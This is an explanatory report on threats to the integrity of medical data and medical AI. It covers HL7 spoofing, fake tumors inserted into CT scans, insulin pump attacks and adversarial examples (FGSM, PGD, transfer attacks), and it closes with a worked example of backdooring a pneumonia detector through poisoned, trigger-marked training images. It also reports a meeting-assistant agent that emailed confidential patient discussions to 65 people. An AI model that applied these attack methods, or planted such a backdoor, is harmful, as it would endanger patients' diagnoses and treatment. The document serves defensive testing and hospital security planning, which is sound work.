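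Laboratory results, admissions and orders mostly travel as messages in a standard format called HL7. A message in version 2, which dates from the late 1980s and is still widely used, is a few lines of text with vertical bars between the fields. The header names the sending system, but that name is plain text, and the usual way of transmitting these messages includes neither encryption nor proof of who sent them. At the Black Hat security conference in 2018, the physicians Christian Dameff and Jeffrey Tully and two computer scientists at the University of California San Diego presented a laboratory test in which they intercepted a normal blood result and altered it to look like diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin. A doctor who believed the altered result might give insulin to a patient who didn't need any.

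FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's newer standard, works more like an ordinary web service. An app requests a particular item from a server, such as a potassium result or a medication list, or sends one to be stored. Most installations encrypt the connection and require a digital token that limits what the app can read and write. This is much more secure than the older HL7 connections, but the token only identifies the app and doesn't verify the data. If an old HL7 connection fed the server a false potassium result, the server will still pass it on over the secure connection.

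Old equipment is a large part of the reason so many hospitals still accept data without proof of origin. Scanners stay in service for a decade or more, and Mirsky and colleagues found that some older equipment does not support encryption. Many hospitals also assumed that their internal network was closed to outsiders. An imaging software company with more than 2,000 installations told the researchers that its hospitals left encryption off because "it is not common practice".

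Hospitals also have a good reason to be lenient. In an interview in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven says that a delay in a hospital can hurt someone, whereas a bank can make customers wait. Ward computers therefore stay logged in for a whole shift, and "break-glass" access lets a clinician open a record in an emergency and justify it later. For the same reason, it is hard to reject a scan that lacks proof of origin when it arrives at night with a patient from another hospital.

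Some archives are open to the internet. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers with a quick search. In 2023 the German consultancy Aplite counted about 3,800 DICOM servers. The methods differed, so the counts don't prove that the number doubled, but they do show that many servers were still exposed in 2023. Outsiders who can reach a server can't necessarily write to it.

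### Adding and removing tumors: the CT-GAN study

In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues showed that software could add lung cancer to a CT scan or remove it convincingly enough to deceive radiologists. Their system used a generative adversarial network, a standard way of making fake images at the time. One neural network produces fakes while a second tries to tell them from real images, and each improves by competing with the other.

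A whole lung scan was too large for the GANs of the day, so the system cut out a small cube around the chosen spot, blanked its center and had a network fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then added realistic noise and pasted the cube back. One network, trained on nodules at least 10 mm across, added cancers, and another, trained on tissue with tiny harmless nodules, removed them. Training used 888 scans from a free public dataset and took 26 hours per network on one graphics card.

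The test used 100 scans, of which 70 were altered. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each spent about ten minutes per scan. A screening model that had won a $1 million lung cancer competition in 2017 also analyzed the scans. For the first 80 scans, the radiologists did not know that any had been altered. Of these, 30 had nodules added, 30 had all their nodules removed, and 20 were unaltered, half of them with cancer.

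The radiologists gave the diagnosis the attacker wanted on 99% of scans with added cancers and 94% of scans with removed ones. (The paper also gives average success rates of 99.2% and 95.8%, which appear to count the screening model as a fourth reader.) Carelessness doesn't explain these results, because the radiologists raised no false alarms on the genuine scans and missed only one genuine cancer case. They thought a third of the fake cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

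The removal figures are inconsistent, though this hardly changes the conclusion. The text says that the attack fooled the screening model every time, but the detailed results show that the model still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans with removals. The detailed results also give the radiologists' figure as 90%.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each type. The radiologists were still misled by 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removed ones. These percentages are rough because there were so few scans and only three readers, but they suggest that warning people helps more with fake tumors than with missing ones. That makes sense, because a removed nodule leaves nothing obvious to examine. The warning also led the radiologists to doubt genuine scans.

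To test whether the neural network was necessary, the researchers compared it with software that pasted ready-made tumors into ten scans. One of the radiologists spotted all ten but also called three genuine scans fake. The crude pasting cut through airways and left noise that didn't match the surrounding image.

CT-GAN changed what the scan showed, so a radiologist who checks the algorithm against the same altered scan is not much of a safeguard. Other attacks use computed changes too faint to see, which can mislead a model but not a radiologist.

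The researchers also tested whether anyone could get access to the scans. With a hospital's permission, they hid a small computer on the cable between a CT scanner and the imaging network, which took 30 seconds. They scanned a medical dummy and found that the images crossed the network in readable form, even in a transmission that was supposed to be encrypted. Within ten minutes they had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff. They tested only one hospital, but the supplier's remark about common practice suggests that it wasn't unusual.

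Later work has improved both the attack and its detection. *M3Dsynth* (Zingarini et al., 2023) produced 8,577 altered lung scans with GANs and with diffusion models, the newer technique behind most image generators. The scans easily fooled automated diagnostic tools. But forensic software trained on such fakes could detect and locate the alterations, even when they were made with a method not used in its training. A hospital would still have to install this software and update it as the fakes change. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker has altered a real patient's scan in this way.

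Records can also be wrong without any attack. An FDA notice from 2014 describes versions of IntelePACS that could store an incomplete file and indicate to the radiologist that it was complete. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge PACS* (2026) describes an archive viewer that could show one patient's thumbnail images while another patient's scan was open. Comparing the received file with the original would catch the incomplete scan but not the Merge error, because the viewer mixed up files that may have been intact. The map therefore has to extend past the archive to the screen or the algorithm.

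### Insulin pumps: from reading to dose in five minutes

The path in an automated insulin system is much shorter. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose and sends the reading by radio to the pump, which calculates and delivers a dose without a clinician seeing the reading first.

A simplified formula shows what a false reading can do:

dose = (reading − target) ÷ sensitivity − insulin still active

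Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. In an invented example, a patient has a true glucose of 110 mg/dL, a target of 120, a sensitivity of 50 and no insulin still active, so the correct dose is zero. If the pump receives a false reading of 250, the formula gives (250 − 120) ÷ 50, or 2.6 units. Just over 1.1 units would lower the patient's glucose to 54 mg/dL, the usual threshold for serious hypoglycemia, and the rest could cause a seizure or unconsciousness. A real pump's calculation is more conservative, but errors of this size are the reason it has safety limits.

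Subtracting active insulin is one of those limits. If the false reading stays at 250, the pump does not give another 2.6 units five minutes later, because the first dose is still working. But once half of that dose has worn off, the formula calls for another 1.3 units, so a false reading that persists can still cause harm. A false low reading makes the pump reduce or stop insulin, and without any insulin a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis within hours.

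Other limits cap each dose and the rate of delivery. MiniMed pumps also leave automatic mode, or prompt the user for a fingerstick blood test, when readings look implausible or when delivery has stayed at its maximum for too long. These checks work better against sudden, extreme errors than against readings that drift slowly from the true value. Some of the caps are adjustable, so anyone who can change the pump's settings can raise them. The amount of insulin in the pump is not much of a limit either, since a full reservoir can hold 300 units, about a week's supply for many adults.

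False readings can kill even without an attacker. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors could read too low for long periods. It reported seven deaths and more than 700 serious injuries worldwide that might be connected. Many people use these sensors without an automated pump, so the case shows the danger of acting on a false reading, whether a person or a machine does it.

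The insulin pump recalls for security flaws mostly involved commands rather than readings. In 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed that he could tamper with his own Medtronic pump by radio. In 2019 Medtronic recalled its older MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps because someone nearby could connect to them, change their settings and make them deliver too much insulin or none. The company couldn't adequately fix the software, so it offered replacements. It identified about 4,000 US patients who might still be using the pumps. The FDA knew of no confirmed injuries.

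Some patients had sought out those pumps. The open radio link was a security flaw, but it was also the pump's most useful feature for them because it let them connect a glucose sensor and a small computer to build their own automated insulin systems, years before they could buy one.

Medtronic also recalled remote controls for some pumps, because an attacker could record the signal for a dose and play it back later. In 2022 it warned about its MiniMed 600 series, which includes an automated model. An attacker would have to be nearby while the patient was pairing the pump with another device. Having to be close limits these attacks to a few victims at a time, but it wouldn't stop a hostile relative. The recalls also show that a map of the pump must include its command channel, because a forged command to deliver insulin bypasses both the sensor and the algorithm.

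Patient data can also be altered on a phone. Preuveneers, who worked on a phone assistant for diabetes in 2008, told Zorz that the first assumption he would now drop is that the phone is a trusted personal device. He worries less about a thief than about all the other apps running on the phone.

### The flaws and agents of 2026

Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, reports that a flaw in Intelerad's archive could let an attacker take over an administrator's session, change or delete study data and lock out legitimate users. Of the year's events, this one bears most directly on data integrity because an intruder can reach the most scans through the archive. The FDA put the recall in Class 2, which it uses when any harm would probably be temporary or reversible, or when serious harm is unlikely. Despite the recall, hospitals kept using the software, and Intelerad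 told them to restrict access while it developed a fix. The recall does not show that anyone altered a scan.

The problem affects more than one supplier. Radiology Business' *'Cybersecurity vulnerability' spurs FDA recall of GE HealthCare image viewers* quotes an FDA notice that login details exposed on the computers that display scans could let an unauthorized person manipulate data. An earlier FDA notice about GE viewers and archives describes much the same danger from discoverable passwords for service accounts. Iversen (2026), in *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*, covers an authentication flaw in a server that works with the scanners. Together, these recalls cover much of the imaging path in the table.

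Google's announcement about its Gemini 4 Argon model is weaker evidence about integrity. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that the model found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, which earlier leading models had missed. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, which is a failure of confidentiality, but it is unknown whether it also let anyone change a record. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed it. A clean result from last year's scanning tool is now weaker evidence that software is secure, because newer tools can find flaws that older ones missed, and attackers can use them too.

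Monitum OT's *Attackers exploit OpenEMR medical record flaws a day after disclosure* (2026) summarizes a report in The Register on OpenEMR, free record software that around 100,000 medical providers use. Attackers targeted unpatched copies a day after a security firm published the first flaws. The firm's test systems recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. The attackers tried to steal database passwords and install hidden programs that would let them back in. A stolen database password may let an attacker change records as well as read them, so a break-in like this at a hospital could compromise the accuracy of patient data as well as its privacy. Because these attacks were recorded on test systems, they don't show how many clinics lost data or whether anyone changed a diagnosis.

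Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) reports that hospitals searched their networks and medical devices after a November scare over a flaw in Java, a widely used programming platform. The American Hospital Association knew of no disruption beyond the work of responding. A good data map makes such a search faster because it shows which machines supply data for which decisions.

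AI agents, which can carry out tasks across several systems on their own, are another possible source of changes to patient data, sometimes without the hospital's knowledge. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. In the same survey, 28% of organizations had agents in regular use. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, which sells access controls. "AI tools" may also include many harmless chatbots, so the first figure doesn't mean that 72% of hospitals have unapproved agents changing records.

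The clearest hospital incident in the article was a leak. In 2024 a meeting assistant joined a call of physicians in Ontario through an old calendar invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Experts quoted by Bettelheim worry that agents with broad access could also modify doctors' orders, or that an outsider could take one over. The worry is reasonable for any program with write access, but there is no known case of this in a hospital yet. The Ontario incident does show that an agent can gain access without hacking, through a legitimate invitation to it or its owner that nobody cancelled.

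### Choosing where to put the defenses

Authentication and encryption can protect against a computer hidden on the cable, as in the CT-GAN test. The scanner and the archive use digital certificates to verify each other's identity, and they encrypt what they send, so the hidden computer cannot read the scan or change it unnoticed. A digital signature made by the scanner would also reveal changes made to the scan in storage. Neither measure helps if the attacker already controls the scanner.

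Restricting write access is often cheaper. An algorithm that reads scans needs permission to read them and to add a result, but not to replace the originals. For agents, Sean Kelly of Imprivata suggests credentials that allow one task for a limited time, according to Bettelheim. Hospitals will still need break-glass access, but a doctor in an emergency usually needs to read a record and add to it, and rarely needs to overwrite an existing scan. Keeping the old version whenever somebody makes a correction would take the doctor no extra time.

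Separate networks make it harder for an intruder to get from an infected office computer to the archive. They can't be completely separate, though, because doctors need to see the scans and clerks need to book them. Mirsky and colleagues designed their attack to run without an internet connection for this reason. Separation also reduces the number of machines to watch, but it doesn't prove that everything inside is genuine.

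Of these defenses, only a second, independent source can catch data that were false from the start. For a pump, that source could be a fingerstick test. For a lung scan, it could be a repeat scan on another machine before surgery, and for Utah's renewals it is the pharmacy database. Two copies of a scan from the same archive are not independent, because they will match even if somebody altered the scan before it got there.

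An alarm that compares a glucose sensor with a fingerstick has to allow for the two to differ by 15%, which can easily happen in a healthy system. An alarm set at 5% would go off constantly and people would learn to ignore it, but one set at 30% leaves an attacker room to shift readings by 25%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a 25% error does to the dose, which the manufacturer can calculate and test.

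If a hospital can't patch an old scanner or afford a new one, it can put the scanner behind a small gateway that accepts scans only from that machine, sends them only to the archive, and encrypts them on the way. The short cable between the scanner and the gateway remains exposed, so it belongs in a locked room. A pump that the patient takes everywhere can't be isolated this way, so if its maker can't fix it, the patient needs a different one.

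If money is short, the amount of human review should determine which protections come first. A hospital whose radiologists read every scan alongside earlier ones can probably start with write permissions and encryption. If patients are sent home on the algorithm's negative result with no further review, a second source is worth paying for first, at least for a sample of the negatives.

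## Testing whether small changes to an input reverse the decision

An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gives the wrong output. The change can be too faint for a radiologist to see, unlike the fake tumors in the CT-GAN study. A test for this weakness measures how large a change must be to reverse the decision. The tester then has to judge whether anyone could make such a change in practice.

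### A risk score with ten inputs

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a simple risk score. The software multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a weight and adds up the results:

log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't, so a 50% risk has log-odds of 0. The measurements are standardized, so each x is the number of standard deviations between the patient's measurement and the average.

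Suppose all ten weights are 0.3 in size, some positive and some negative, and the software flags anyone whose risk is above 50%. A patient with a 55% risk has log-odds of 0.2. An attacker shifts every measurement by 0.2 standard deviations in whichever direction lowers the score. Each shift lowers the log-odds by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so all ten lower it by 0.6, from 0.2 to −0.4. The risk falls to about 40%, and the software no longer flags the patient. If one of the measurements is blood pressure, with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, the attacker changes it by only 4 mmHg. Two readings taken a few minutes apart can easily differ by that much.

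If the score had a thousand inputs with weights of 0.03, a shift of 0.02 in each would have the same effect, because 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.02 is also 0.6. The blood pressure reading would change by 0.4 mmHg.

The longer score is no more sensitive than the shorter one to ordinary differences between patients. If the inputs vary independently, both scores spread patients out equally, because the squared weights add up to 0.9 in each. Random shifts of 0.02, up or down, in the longer score's inputs would mostly cancel and typically move the log-odds by about 0.02. The attacker moves the log-odds thirty times as far by shifting all thousand inputs in the harmful direction.

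Images are vulnerable to small changes because they have so many inputs. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for these models, has about 150,000. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many of them behave much like one when the input changes only very slightly.

### Calculating the harmful change

An attacker of a neural network needs to know whether to raise or lower each input. The *loss*, written L, measures how wrong the model's output is. A common version is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the patient in the example really is at risk, the attack raises the loss from 0.60 to 0.91.

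The *gradient* of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one number for each input, showing how fast the loss rises as that input rises. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise it. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published in 2014, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

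Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and ε (epsilon) is the most that any single value in the input may change. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε. Applying the formula to the risk score with ε = 0.2 gives the attack described above.

A neural network's gradient changes as the input changes, so one big step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

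xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L))

The step size is α, and Π stands for projection, which moves any input that exceeds the limit back to it. If a pixel starts at 0.500, with a limit of 0.020 and steps of 0.005, four upward steps take it to 0.520. A fifth takes it to 0.525, and the projection returns it to 0.520.

### Attacks without the model's parameters

An attacker who sees only a model's outputs can search by trial and error, submitting small changes to the input and keeping those that move the output in the desired direction. Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested two such attacks in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, on a model that outlines nodules in the thyroid gland. Each attack had 500 tries per image. One added speckle, the graininess natural to ultrasound, around the edge of the outline. Over 31 nodules, it reduced the average overlap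 with the radiologists' outlines from 0.76 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. The other, a general-purpose attack on single pixels, reduced it only to 0.75.

Knowing what ultrasound looks like evidently helped a great deal. But the search scored each try using the radiologists' outline, which a real attacker might not have, and no clinician checked whether the altered images looked normal. A hospital could also notice 500 nearly identical submissions, or limit how many it accepts.

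Transfer attacks avoid this exposure because the attacker develops the image on a substitute model and submits only the finished version. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach with a single noise pattern that works on almost any image. They attacked seven foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks on which developers build more specific tools, here for reading tissue slides. They calculated the pattern on one model in about 13 minutes, using 900 images and one consumer graphics card. It cut that model's accuracy at naming nine types of tissue from about 97% to 12%, roughly the level of guessing. The same pattern cut a second model's accuracy from 96% to 49% and a third's from 97% to 26%, although they had used neither model to calculate it.

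Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, as the arithmetic of the risk score suggests. The limit on changes to each pixel was fairly generous, at 20 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. The models also classified small patches of tissue, whereas a diagnosis normally combines thousands of patches from a whole slide. The researchers expect slide-level diagnosis to suffer too but did not test this.

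### Finlayson's three classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues built three image classifiers modeled on well-known medical systems. One was trained to detect diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, one collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The researchers made all three by further training a standard network, ResNet-50, on public medical images.

They attacked each classifier in two ways. Projected gradient descent (PGD), with 20 steps and a limit of 0.02, added noise that they judged invisible. An adversarial patch added an obvious colored blotch that could go anywhere on any image. They ran both attacks with full knowledge of the classifier, and again using a separately trained substitute of the same design. As a control, they pasted on a patch from a real image that the classifier had very confidently placed in the wrong category.

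| Accuracy on | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint noise, full knowledge | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint noise, from a substitute | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, full knowledge | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, from a substitute | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

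When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifiers, the faint noise reversed every correct answer. The classifiers' average confidence in those wrong answers was 100%, so a rule that escalates only uncertain cases would have caught almost none of them. The results from attacks built on a substitute model are probably a better guide to a real attack, though an outsider might not know which network design a vendor had used.

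Later papers sometimes overstate what this work showed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that attacks can flip diagnoses "in ways that can directly impact patient outcomes". The original experiments involved no patients or commercial products, and nobody tested whether clinicians could see the noise.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, fell to about 25% accuracy under PGD attacks after ordinary training on medical data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites an experiment in which changing each pixel by at most 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255, cut accuracy to 26% on CT, 24% on mammograms and 6% on MRI. *LatAtk* summarizes a finding by Ma and colleagues that attacks on medical images need smaller changes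 than attacks on everyday photographs, but that software can detect those changes more easily.

### Records, billing codes and wording

Many changes to a medical record would make no sense, whereas a pixel in an image can change slightly without looking wrong. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, distinguishes three kinds of limit on such changes. Some entries can't change at all, such as a date of birth that the insurer already has. Each value must be valid in itself, so the number of previous operations must be a whole number. Related entries must also agree, so an attack that lowers a patient's body mass index has to change the weight to match. Only 13 of the 53 studies respected all three limits, so published success rates may count attacks that rely on impossible records.

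*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacked four models that use a patient's history to predict how soon they will develop acute kidney injury. The attack could add, remove or replace diagnosis and drug codes, and had access only to the models' predictions. Each model's score was how often it put two patients in the right order of urgency, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One model's score fell from 0.69 to 0.06, so it ranked patients almost exactly backward. Random edits lowered that score only to 0.56.

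The attack was close to a worst case, because it edited the records of all 3,549 test patients and pushed each prediction in a direction based on the patient's true outcome. Its plausibility check was also weak. The attack added only codes related to ones already in the record, and it stopped when a neural network scored the edited history as less than 90% similar to the original. The diagnosis it added most often was still a heart attack, which a doctor who knew the patient would surely question.

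Changes of wording can be much harder to challenge. In their *Science* article, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an algorithm that estimates the risk of opioid abuse from a doctor's notes. Changing "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence" moves the patient from high risk to low. They also suggest a sympathetic attacker, a physician who types particular phrases so that a patient in severe pain gets a drug the algorithm would otherwise refuse.

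For records and notes, a tester could start by asking clinicians and billing staff which edits each attacker could justify if questioned. With ten inputs and a few allowed values for each, software can often try every combination. A clinician could also write several versions of a note with the same meaning, and the tester could count how often the decision changes.

### What the defenses cost

*Adversarial training* is the best-established defense. In each round of training, the developer attacks the current model by finding the most harmful change within ε for each image, then adjusts the parameters so that the model still gives the right answer.

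Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, compared ordinary and hardened models on five sets of small medical images. With changes to the image limited to 4/255, ordinary models scored almost 0% against AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks, while hardened models scored between 57% and 74%. But the hardened models lost between 2 and 12 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images, and training them took about ten times as much computing.

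An experiment in the same paper helps explain the loss of accuracy. The researchers altered each training image until a model put it in a randomly chosen category, then labeled the image with that category. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged and mostly mislabeled. A new model trained only on these images still scored 82% at detecting pneumonia in genuine chest X-rays, where guessing would score 50%. It must have learned from faint patterns that people can't see but that are associated with the disease. Adversarial training makes a model ignore such patterns, so it loses some accuracy.

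Hardening is worthwhile only if attacks are frequent enough. On slides of bowel tissue, it lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 57.5%. If every mistake does equal harm, hardening reduces total harm only when attackers have altered more than about 18% of the images. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm, the threshold is about 2%. Few hospitals have reason to expect even 2% of their images to be altered, but an insurer that receives photographs from clinics it suspects of fraud might.

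This calculation leaves out a second benefit of hardening. On most of the image sets, the hardened models did much better on images with accidental flaws such as blur and poor contrast. Accuracy on degraded retinal scans rose from 28% to 61%. This may be a better reason for a hospital to want a hardened model than protection against attacks. But the researchers did not compare hardening with the simpler remedy of including blurred images in ordinary training.

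A *certified bound* is a proof that no change within a stated limit can reverse a particular decision. In the ten-input risk score, the absolute values of the weights add up to 3, so shifting every input by ε moves the log-odds by at most 3ε. The patient at 55% is 0.2 above the threshold in log-odds, so changing each measurement by less than 0.067 cannot remove the flag.

For large neural networks, the usual method is randomized smoothing, in which the software classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and takes the majority answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than a certain radius, which grows with the amount of noise and the size of the majority. With noise of 0.25 on a 0–1 scale and a 99% majority, the radius is about 0.58. The radius applies to the whole change to the image (the square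 root of the sum of the squared changes), so if the change is spread evenly over 150,000 inputs, the guarantee covers only up to 0.0015 each, less than half a brightness level. More noise widens the guarantee but makes the image harder to read, and classifying many copies takes extra computing.

*Input processing* tries to remove the harmful change before the image reaches the model. It takes little computation and needs no retraining. In the thyroid study, a slight blur followed by a filter that smooths out stray pixels raised the overlap under the speckle attack from 0.47 to 0.57, recovering about a third of what was lost. It lowered the overlap on unaltered images by only 0.003. There was no significant improvement against another attack, which altered the texture of the whole image, but a test on 31 images had little chance of detecting a small one.

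An *ensemble* combines several predictions, in the hope that an attack will not corrupt them all. Dietrich and McShannon ran one model on five slightly different versions of each image and combined the answers, which raised the overlap to 0.55 without reducing ordinary accuracy. Several different models should do better if they fail in different ways, but one pattern damaged all seven of Wang and colleagues' models.

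### Attacking the defense as well

The thyroid attacks were all designed against the undefended model, so the figures measure how well the defenses work against an attacker who doesn't know about them. An attacker who does know will target the whole system, including the filter. The researchers acknowledge this. They could easily have tested such an attack by allowing the same 500 tries and passing each one through the filter before it reached the model.

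The failure of earlier defenses is good reason to insist on such a test. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that many proposed defenses were ineffective against stronger attacks. Finlayson and colleagues describe a similar failure in 2018, when researchers quickly broke a series of promising defenses that worked by obscuring the gradient.

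A defense that rounds every pixel to a few levels makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then has no direction to follow and fails, although images that reverse the decision still exist. An attacker can get around this by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient, or by using a substitute model. If the defense adds random changes, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them.

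PGD should succeed at least as often as the one-step method, and an attack with full knowledge of the model should succeed at least as often as one built on a substitute model. If either does worse, the gradient attack is probably not working properly. Success should also approach 100% when the limit on changes is raised until the attacker can replace the entire image. If it doesn't, the attack is broken and the model's good score is not evidence that it resists attacks.

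### Choosing ε in clinical units

Researchers often limit the size of input changes, ε, to values such as 4/255 because earlier papers did. A hospital needs a limit that reflects what an attacker could do to its data, and the same ε can allow very different changes. Radiologists measure CT brightness in Hounsfield units, with air at −1,000 and water at 0. If the software converts a range of 1,500 units to a 0–1 scale, as it might for lungs, an ε of 0.02 is 30 units. If it converts a range of 400 units, as it might for soft tissue, the same ε is 8 units.

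For a table of measurements, each input needs its own limit on how far the test can change it, rather than one standardized ε. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations might change blood pressure by 4 mmHg, which nobody could dispute, but change age by three years, which is easy to check.

It is sensible to start with changes as small as the normal variation between repeated measurements, since nobody can prove that a change of that size is false. The tester should then go up to the largest change that the system's other checks would let through. If an insulin pump's fingerstick alarm is set at 30%, the tester would try errors just under 30%. Testing should stop where the change would make a different decision correct. If someone raises a potassium result from normal to dangerous, the algorithm is right to react, and the remedy is to protect the data. The natural measure of a change to billing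 codes is the number of codes changed, and for a patch on an image it is the share of the image covered.

The results should be reported as a curve over several limits on the size of the change, and it helps to express them as numbers of patients. With the ten-input score and a limit of 0.2, an attacker can remove the flag from anyone whose risk is between 50% and about 65%. The hospital can count its patients in that range and consider what would happen to them without the flag.

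### What a test report must state

Seemingly small omissions can make a result useless. Even Finlayson's paper gives its limit on the change as 0.02 without saying whether pixel values ran from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. In the second case, the permitted change is half as large relative to the range.

Success rates can be even more misleading. Curl and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model is wrong afterward, which seems to include images it would have got wrong anyway. They also used networks trained on everyday photographs, not on the medical tasks. By their count, a model that classifies only 100 of 1,000 images correctly would have a 90% "success rate" before any attack. This probably explains why success hardly changed when they made the limit on the size of the change 16 times as large. They conclude that success has little to do with the size of the change, whereas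 Wang and colleagues, using classifiers trained for the task, found that damage grew steadily with the limit.

Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) report in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* that a combined defense blocked 72% of adversarial inputs with a 3% loss of accuracy. But the attack in their methods section corrupts the training data, and they don't state a limit on how much an input can be changed, so a hospital can't tell what the defense blocked.

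A usable report should state:

- the exact version of the model, with its decision threshold and any filters or defenses switched on
- what the attacker knew, how many tries they had, and whether they had the correct answers
- the limit in the software's units and in clinical units, with the number and size of the steps
- accuracy before the attack, and under random noise of the same size
- the success rate among cases the model had got right, with missed disease and false alarms counted separately
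- who judged whether the changes were visible or plausible
- how the testers adapted the attack to each defense.

*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) is a good example of how to report the limits of robustness testing. It states that it used only standard one-step attacks and short runs of PGD, that an attacker who adapted to the model might do better, and that its results are a stress test rather than a guarantee.

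### Why an attacker might not just replace the file

Anyone who can alter a scan by a fraction of a percent can usually replace it with a different scan. An intruder who controls the archive and wants an algorithm to miss a cancer could substitute a healthy person's images. If nobody looks at the scan and nothing checks whose it is, this is easier and more reliable than computing a small change that reverses the decision. In that case, testing the algorithm against faint noise measures little of the risk from this intruder, and the hospital would do better to spend the money on write permissions and digital signatures for scans.

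An attacker has more reason to keep changes small when a human also looks at the image. A radiologist who remembers the patient or compares the scan with last year's might notice that the anatomy has changed, but faint noise leaves nothing obvious to notice.

The case for testing small changes is strongest when the attacker is the person who is supposed to submit the image. A dermatologist seeking payment for an operation has to send a photograph of the right patient. Finlayson and colleagues note in *Science* that retinas, X-rays and skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer can compare each image with the patient's earlier ones and search for duplicates. These checks would catch a photograph of someone else, but adding faint noise to a photograph of the right patient leaves the identifying features intact. Finlayson and colleagues expect fraud to move from submitting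 other people's images to altering the right patient's.

A dishonest submitter may not need to calculate anything. Finlayson and colleagues note that rotating an image to a particular angle can be enough to fool a model, and that a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. It would be hard to call it fraud if someone took twenty unedited photographs and sent the one that produced the decision they wanted. A test for this kind of system should therefore include rotations, changes of lighting and repeated shots, which are easy to try.

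Recording a digital fingerprint of the image file when the photograph is taken would expose noise added later, but it would not detect a patch stuck to the lens or a favourable photograph chosen from several. Where the submitter has money at stake, the insurer could instead have someone independent take the photograph, at least for a random sample of claims. This would add an expense for each claim sampled but would not reduce diagnostic accuracy.

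## Checking training data and acquired models for planted errors

An attacker can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it. *Data poisoning* means planting false or altered examples in the training data so that the model learns an error. A *backdoor* is a planted error that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small mark on an X-ray or an odd phrase in a doctor's note. Most other kinds of poisoning can affect any patient whose case fits the false pattern the model learned.

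### How training turns false examples into a rule

Suppose an attacker wants a pneumonia detector to report certain patients as healthy. The attacker takes X-rays that show pneumonia, labels them healthy and adds the same small mark to each, one that no other training image has. The attacker then adds these X-rays to the training set.

The risk score from the previous section shows what happens next. Give it one more input, t, which is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if it isn't, and let its weight v start at 0. After each example, training adjusts the weight:

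change in v = −η(p − y)t

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, p is the risk the model predicted, and y is the label (1 for sick, 0 for healthy). In a clean image t is 0, so only the poisoned images change v, and they all lower it.

A patient with pneumonia might have log-odds of 3, or a risk of 95%. With a learning rate of 0.05 and the other weights held fixed, about 130 poisoned images lower v, the weight on the mark, to −4. If that patient's X-ray carries the mark, the log-odds fall to −1 and the risk to 27%. That number of poisoned images is the same whether there are ten thousand clean images or a million.

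Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because an honestly collected test set has no marked images, so v never affects the results.

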